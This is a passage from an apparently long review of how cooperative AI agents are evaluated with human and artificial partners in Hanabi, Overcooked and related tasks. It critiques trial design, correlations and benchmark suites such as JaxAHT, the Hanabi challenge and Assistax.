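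Agents trained by Off-Belief Learning, which at its first level teaches an agent to take hints literally, were among the highest rated, above the rule-based bots. Other-Play again did poorly, with ratings similar to the rule-based SmartBot's.

Siu and colleagues then checked which measurements of an agent predicted its teamwork ratings. The table gives the correlations, with and without a bot that chose its moves at random.

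| Measurement | All eight agents | Without the random bot |
|---|---|---|
| Score with people | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with copies of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with separately trained agents of the same kind | – | 0.23 |
| Score with agents of other kinds | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Variety of its actions | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

The random bot makes nearly all the scores look more informative than they are. It scores badly with everybody and everybody dislikes it, so any measure that detects a very weak player seems to predict people's ratings. Without the bot, an agent's score with other kinds of agents barely predicts how people rate that agent. Other-Play scored highest with other kinds of agents, at 16.4 points, while the best Off-Belief Learning agent scored 14.8.

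The paper emphasises that an agent's scores with other AI agents predict people's ratings better than its score with people does, but this depends on the comparison. Self-play scores are the better predictor only if the random bot is included. Without it, scores with separately trained agents of the same kind predict ratings slightly better (0.23 against 0.20), but the 0.23 also leaves out the rule-based bots, so the two figures cover different sets of agents.

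The significance levels published with these small correlations imply that the analysis treated about 480 ratings, two from each person, as separate observations. But the measurements made without people take only eight values, one per agent, so the results look more certain than a sample of eight agents can justify. Treating the ratings separately also keeps the correlations low, because people rate the same agent differently and no measurement of the agent alone can explain those differences.

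Visible mistakes seem to matter to people. Siu and colleagues gave participants a button to press when the partner's last move seemed questionable. When participants pressed it after the agent played a card, that card was already known to be unplayable 43% of the time. The researchers also estimate that discarding a known playable card one percentage point more often lowers the agent's rating by 9 points. However, apart from the random bot, no agent discarded such cards in more than about 0.5% of its moves, so this estimate extrapolates beyond the data.

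The study did not use human proxies, programs that imitate people, as test partners because their developers had not published them. It therefore doesn't show whether scores with human proxies predict people's ratings. Encouragingly, Off-Belief Learning scored far higher than Other-Play with two-player human proxies in the Hanabi challenge of Dizdarević and colleagues, and people in this study also rated it higher, although the Other-Play agents were not identical.

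### Recorded people and live ones

Another way to avoid repeated human trials is to replay what people did. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, using a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle each try to cross a junction first. Unlike in the cooking game, each player has a separate score. Players lose points for changing speed and earn 50 for crossing first. In a collision, the vehicle loses 100 points and the pedestrian loses 150.

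The researchers recorded 3,456 encounters between 96 people. Five language models then took over one player at chosen moments while the other repeated its recorded movements. A recording can't react, so each test lasted only two seconds. The models were also too slow to play live. For that, the researchers trained small, fast programs to copy the decisions of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under four sets of instructions:

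- a plain description of the game;
- advice to work out what the other player intends;
- advice to put avoiding a collision first;
- three norms drawn from the recordings, which are to make the outcome clear early, to yield when the other player presses on and press on when the other yields, and to respect whoever has the advantage.

In live games with people, teams with the program that followed the norms scored almost four times as many points as teams with the program given the plain description. They also scored 12% more than teams with the cautious program, 51% more than teams with the program that considered the other player's intentions, and 43% more than pairs of people. The program that followed the norms also did best of the four when the programs played each other, so results with artificial partners again predicted which program would do best with people.

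Results with the recordings were a less reliable guide to the runners-up. In several models, advice to consider the other player's intentions had not significantly reduced collision risk. With people, however, the published ratios imply that it raised the team's score to about two and a half times that of the plain description. One test estimates risk over two seconds and the other counts points at the end, so they measure different things, but a designer who relied on the recordings could have dropped the advice too early.

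Tests with different artificial partners can also lead to different conclusions about what makes an agent work. With recorded players, respect for the other side's advantage sometimes added no benefit beyond the other two norms. That norm was essential when programs played copies of themselves, because two identical players need some reason for one to go first. The live trial tested the three norms together, so it does not show which result applies to people.

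### Why trials are hard to compare

The trials differ in ways that could change a ranking even if the agents were identical.

| Trial | People | Recruited through | Games per person | Length of a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 | Mechanical Turk | One type of agent in five kitchens | 400 steps in a minute |
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | Prolific | 20, with several agents | 300 steps in a minute |
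| Wang and colleagues | 145 | A university | 14, with seven agents | 400 steps in about a minute |
| Siu and colleagues | 241 | University pool and mailing lists | 8, with two agents | A full game of Hanabi |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | Prolific | 6, with six agents | 200 steps |

Online recruits are quick to find, but they are not representative of future users. Strouse and colleagues accepted only people in the United States who had completed at least 20 earlier studies on Prolific, with an approval rate of at least 95%. These people are used to following instructions on a screen. Siu and colleagues excluded anyone who got too many questions about the rules wrong. Both choices reduce noise but remove the confused or careless partners whom an agent would meet outside a study.

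If each person plays with only one agent, as in the trial of Carroll and colleagues, one agent's group may contain better players. Having everyone play with every agent avoids this, but people improve within minutes, so later agents get more experienced partners. Randomising the order spreads this advantage evenly over the agents. Carroll and colleagues gave everyone the kitchens in the same order, so the differences they found between kitchens partly reflect practice.

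An agent's speed can matter as much as its cooperation. In these cooking trials, an agent can act at every step, or five to seven times a second. People stand still for much of the game, and one participant told Strouse and colleagues about moving more slowly than their partners. An agent can therefore raise the score by doing most of the work itself. Li and colleagues slowed their agents to the pace of an average player when they tested TALENTS, but this means their scores aren't comparable with those from trials without a speed limit.

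Payment affects how hard people try. Strouse and colleagues paid for every soup, so people had a reason to try in every game. Wang and colleagues offered 5 yuan for reaching 160 points in a kitchen with any of the agents, so people had less reason to try once they had reached that score.

A trial's result may also depend on which training run produced the agent, since two runs of the same method can produce agents with different habits. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues drew each participant's partner at random from eight separately trained agents per method. Their result is therefore better evidence about the method than a trial of a single agent would be.

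Few trials compare an agent with a human partner under the same conditions. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), which develops questionnaires about teamwork, includes a Hanabi study designed for this comparison. Each of the 94 participants played two games with another person, two with a rule-based bot derived from human play, and two with an agent trained by playing with that bot.

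In the trials in the table, nobody played more than about five games with one type of agent, so the results mostly reflect first impressions. An agent with odd but consistent habits may do badly in the first minute and well after an hour, once its partner has learned what to expect. Tests with a proxy that has no memory of earlier games cannot reveal that improvement, and trials this short can barely reveal it.

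## What must a benchmark suite cover?

A benchmark suite is a set of tasks and test partners with a fixed way of scoring. Researchers usually test a new agent on a suite long before they test it with people, if they test it with people at all, so gaps in the suite can determine which methods they pursue.

### Tasks that separate good agents from bad

When Wang and colleagues compared seven training methods in Overcooked, the scores in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination were too close to show which methods were better. Even self-play did well in both. The researchers noticed that the cooks in these kitchens share few resources. In Forced Coordination, for example, the layout determines who does what. Scores differed more in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, where both cooks use everything.

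Wang and colleagues then tried kitchens that need more cooperation:

- In Bothway Coordination, a counter separates the cooks, but both have onions and pots. Only one side has the dishes and the serving counter. The cooks can pass things in both directions and divide the work in several ways.
- In Blocked Corridor, a passage one person wide joins the two halves of the kitchen. The cooks have to take turns or pass things across spare counters.
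- New versions of three classic kitchens have several recipes, with up to five soups made from onions and tomatoes.

The methods' scores differ more in these kitchens. Wang and colleagues advise designers to start by making the task itself more complex, for example by adding recipes.

A wide spread is useful only if it comes from cooperation. Some of it may not, because more recipes also make a kitchen harder for a cook working alone. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) sets a stricter condition, that the best way to play must depend on hidden characteristics of the partner. *JaxAHT* checks something similar by pairing each test partner with the best responses to all the others. A partner usually did better with its own best response, although some partners from the same training algorithm could share one.

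*JaxAHT* also left Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination out of its main study because of Wang and colleagues' result. Leaving them out saves computing time, but a kitchen's difficulty can vary between studies, as the experiments on state blocking showed.

### Tests for rare situations

An average score over whole games can hide occasional failures. To catch such failures, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed the idea of *unit tests* from software engineering, where each test checks that a program gives the right answer in one specific case.

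In one Overcooked test, the agent is blocking a partner who is carrying soup to the serving counter and will only take the direct route. The agent passes if it moves aside within a time limit. Because a trained agent may pass from one square and fail from the next, the test has several versions with the cooks and objects in slightly different places. The researchers ran the tests 50 times and scored the agent by its share of successes.

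There are ten kinds of test. Five put the agent in an unusual situation, such as a kitchen with far too many objects on the counters. Three, including one with a blocked path, depend on what the partner is doing. In the last two, the partner stands still or acts at random, and the agent has to notice this and take over the partner's work.

Knott and colleagues compared the test results with the average return that agents earned with 20 artificial partners. Half of these partners were clones of human players, and half were planning programs with humanlike flaws, such as pausing to think. The two measures often gave conflicting results. Agents that began their practice games from situations in recorded human games generally passed more tests, but their average return stayed the same if they had practised with clones and fell if they had practised with planning programs. A researcher who looked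 only at average return would have seen no reason to use this kind of practice.

Agents that practised with a mixture of clones and planning programs earned a higher average return than agents that practised with clones alone, but their test scores were about the same. The return was probably higher because the 20 partners were also such a mixture.

Average return and test results disagree most clearly for the human models. The clones earned an average return of 71.8, and planning programs fitted to human play earned 77.7. But the clones passed only 21% of the tests with unusual situations, while the planning programs passed 81%.

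No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%, but these agents date from 2021, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones. A planning program with almost no memory, set to be as capable as possible, passed 75% of the tests meant to require memory. Sensible play is therefore often enough to pass these tests, and a pass does not prove that the agent recognised what kind of partner it had.

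The unit tests cover only situations that somebody thought of and in which the right action is obvious. For example, when the partner's hands are empty, fetching either an onion or a dish may be sensible, so Knott and colleagues left such cases out. Much of cooperation consists of such choices, so unit tests can supplement whole-game scores but not replace them. ZSC-Eval, JaxAHT and the Hanabi challenge all rank agents by whole games, so a rare failure affects the ranking only if a test partner happens to trigger it.

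### Partners with different skills, roles and conventions

Earlier results show why partners must vary in more than one way. Agents in Overcooked fell further short of the best response with skilled partners than with moderately skilled ones, and Off-Belief Learning did far worse with a strict Hanabi bot than with human proxies. A suite with only moderately skilled partners, or only human proxies, would have missed these weaknesses.

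A partner's role matters because it changes what the agent should do. One of the hand-written cooks in *JaxAHT* only brings onions, another only handles dishes and deliveries, and a third does everything. An agent that always delivers soup suits the onion cook but duplicates the work of the dish cook.

In physical care, people also differ in what their bodies can do and how they like to be touched. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) simulates a robot arm that helps a person with five tasks: scratching an itch, brushing teeth, eating, washing an arm and lifting a weak arm. The simulated person can help, for example by turning their head towards the spoon. Some simulated people have tremors, weak joints or a limited range of movement. They also have preferences about how hard the robot presses, how fast it moves and how often it breaks and renews contact. Satisfying these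 preferences can earn up to about half of the total reward.

Hinckeldey and colleagues trained 630 such partners for each task. In their main test, the robot practised with the five that cared most about speed, then worked with the other 625. They chose those five to make the new partners as different as possible. The robot did much worse with the new partners, almost entirely because it failed to satisfy their preferences, even though its input included them. The gap was considerably smaller when the robot practised with more partners or with partners chosen at random.

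The same robot-training method can look good or bad depending on how researchers divide partners between training and testing. A suite should fix that division and explain it, because an "unseen" partner may be only a slight variation on a familiar one.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* raises a different objection, that varied and unseen partners may not resemble anyone the agent will meet in real use. Apart from cross-play, the study therefore tested its Hanabi programs only with human proxies and a bot that follows human conventions. This makes sense for claims about people who play that way. But the proxies and the bot all follow the same family of conventions, so they cannot show how an agent copes with people who play differently. Varied artificial partners can at least expose some failures to adapt to other ways of playing.

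### Teams of more than two

An agent with one unfamiliar partner only has to understand that partner, but in a larger team it may have two unfamiliar partners who also don't work well with each other.

Wang and colleagues tested this in the football game with three attackers. The agent under test controlled one or two attackers, and test partners controlled the rest. They used six partners in 168 combinations, ran ten games per combination, and repeated this for three training runs of each method.

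In football, self-play came last, as it did in Overcooked, and E3T came second to last with 66% of the best response's result. Wang and colleagues say that the two games gave similar rankings, but the other five methods were too close to rank in football. The published scores pool results from teams with one stranger and teams with two, so they do not show how much harder a second stranger makes the game.

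The Hanabi challenge gives stronger evidence that team size matters. Eight of its first entries played both two-player and three-player games with human proxies. Calculated from the published averages, the rank correlation between the two sets of results is −0.05, so the two-player ranking did not predict the three-player one. The best response to a clone came first of the eight with two players and fifth with three. Without the two DeepSeek-R1 entries, which played far fewer games, the correlation is 0.49, still modest. The human proxies also differ between the two versions, so team size may not be the only cause.

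### Partners that stay unseen

If researchers can download the test partners, they can train agents with them, or try many versions of an agent and publish the one that happens to suit those partners. Dizdarević and colleagues designed the Hanabi challenge to prevent both. The human proxies stay on the organisers' computers, behind an interface that sends an entrant's agent only what a Hanabi player could see. Entrants who register an experiment receive a private key for its single run of 1,000 games, and the average and median scores go on a public leaderboard.

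The single run matters because the best result from repeated attempts is partly luck. If a team enters 20 equally good agents for 1,000 games each, and individual game scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, the best of the 20 averages will be about half a point too high by chance alone.

Hiding the partners also has drawbacks. Outsiders cannot study why an agent failed with a proxy, train a best response to the proxy, or check it for faults. The test is available only as long as someone maintains it. Evaluating one trained agent does not show whether another training run of the same method would do as well.

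Researchers with ties to a hidden test may also be able to use it more freely than outsiders. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* reports results with the two-player proxies for more than 70 policies, at 1,024 games per pairing. One of its authors, Jakob Foerster, helped to create the challenge.

*JaxAHT* and Assistax instead publish their test partners, so anyone can repeat the experiments, examine failures and correct mistakes, such as best-response returns that are too low. Other researchers could also train agents with the published partners, and only good faith prevents this. *JaxAHT* reduces the risk of tuning an agent to the test by using separate validation partners to choose each method's settings. However, these partners came from the same four training algorithms as many of the test partners, so the chosen settings may still suit partners of that kind.

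Open partners are better for developing and understanding methods, while hidden ones are better for checking a final claim. A suite could offer both by publishing most of its partners and keeping a small, different group hidden for registered tests.

### More than one game

*OvercookedV2* warns that a research field can overfit to one game, as happened when researchers tested most methods for zero-shot coordination only in Hanabi. It adds that its own benchmark should not be the only test either.

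The ranking of methods can change a lot from one game to another. In Hanabi, Off-Belief Learning did far better than Other-Play with two-player human proxies. But in one version of the card game Yokai, separately trained Off-Belief agents averaged 2.8 points with each other, while Other-Play agents averaged 4.8. In a version that required players to rely on imperfect memory, Other-Play agents scored zero even with copies of themselves. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 6.9 and 6.5 points in cross-play in that version, more than the 5.7 that pairs of people averaged over 25 games. In Hanabi, however, such programs have lower cross-play scores than the best trained networks.

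In September 2026, *JaxAHT* published the broadest controlled comparison so far. Its suite has test partners for Level-Based Foraging, Overcooked and Hanabi:

| Game | Hand-written partners | Partners from human play |
|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 12 strategies, such as going to the nearest food or waiting for the partner | Human-regularised reinforcement learning |
| Overcooked | Three roles, with adjustable habits | Clones |
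| Hanabi | Eight bots | None included; the developers refer users to the Hanabi challenge |

All three games also have partners made by several training methods. To check that the partners behave differently, the developers trained a network to recognise each partner from recordings of its games with its best response. The recordings formed mostly separate groups, so the partners are distinguishable, but the network may rely on differences that do not matter to a teammate.

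The main study used five tasks: a foraging grid in two sizes, Cramped Room, Coordination Ring, and a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. Methods that create their own practice partners had 195 million training steps in total for each task, and methods that received ready-made partners had 30 million. Both budgets doubled in Coordination Ring. For most methods, the developers tried 140 combinations of settings on every task. Settings changed the results greatly, so comparing a carefully tuned new method with an untuned old one gives little evidence about the methods themselves.

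This much tuning is practical only if training is fast. The developers estimate that 300 training runs of one method would take 202 hours with older software. Their library completed the runs in about two hours on a single GPU.

No method was best on every task, but ROTATE, Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi were the strongest overall, and each came first on at least one. COLE was often the weakest. The developers were surprised by how well Fictitious Co-Play and TrajeDi did, since newer methods were supposed to fix their weaknesses. They suspect that earlier comparisons controlled computing budgets less strictly. CoMeDi may have benefited from test partners made by the same method, but BRDiv and LBRDiv had the same advantage and were not among the strongest, so this advantage cannot explain the whole ranking.

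The study also compared a standard agent with memory to two methods, LIAM and MeLIBA, that explicitly model the partner from the game so far. In foraging, all three did about equally well. In small Hanabi, the two modelling methods did markedly worse. In Overcooked, MeLIBA clearly beat the standard agent in both kitchens, and LIAM beat it in Cramped Room.

The developers think this is because cooks need complementary roles, so the right action depends heavily on who the partner is. In the other games, a standard agent may learn enough about its partner unaided, and having to describe the partner as well may interfere with learning to score. This is plausible, but Overcooked was the only game with such roles, and it differs from the others in many other ways. A test in several games with and without roles would show whether roles are the reason. Testing only on Overcooked would have led a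 researcher to conclude that explicit partner modelling helps, while testing only on Hanabi would have led to the opposite conclusion.

### Current suites compared

None of the seven suites in the table combines several games, teams of more than two and hidden partners. Some cover needs that the others leave out, such as hidden information in *OvercookedV2* and conversation in CollabBench. A suite must also include new kitchens, as the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge does.

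| Suite | Tasks | Players per team | How test partners differ | What researchers keep out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | Nine Overcooked kitchens and one football scene | 2 or 3 | Preferences and skill | Test partners, which anyone can recreate with the toolkit |
| Hanabi challenge | Hanabi | 2 or 3 | Little; all imitate players who share a family of conventions | Test partners, hidden behind an interface |
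| *JaxAHT* | Foraging, Overcooked and Hanabi | 2 | Roles, conventions and training method; some imitate people | Test partners, although they are public |
| Assistax | Five care tasks | 2 | Preferences, physical ability and learned habits | Test partners, although they are public |
| *OvercookedV2* | Six kitchens with hidden recipes | 2 | Only by training run, since agents play others trained by the same method | Games with agents from other training runs |
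| Overcooked Generalisation Challenge | Generated kitchens for training, classic and altered ones for testing | 2 | Skill and learned habits | Test kitchens |
| CollabBench | A household game and five Overcooked kitchens | 2 | Personality and style of communication | Player profiles used in the test |
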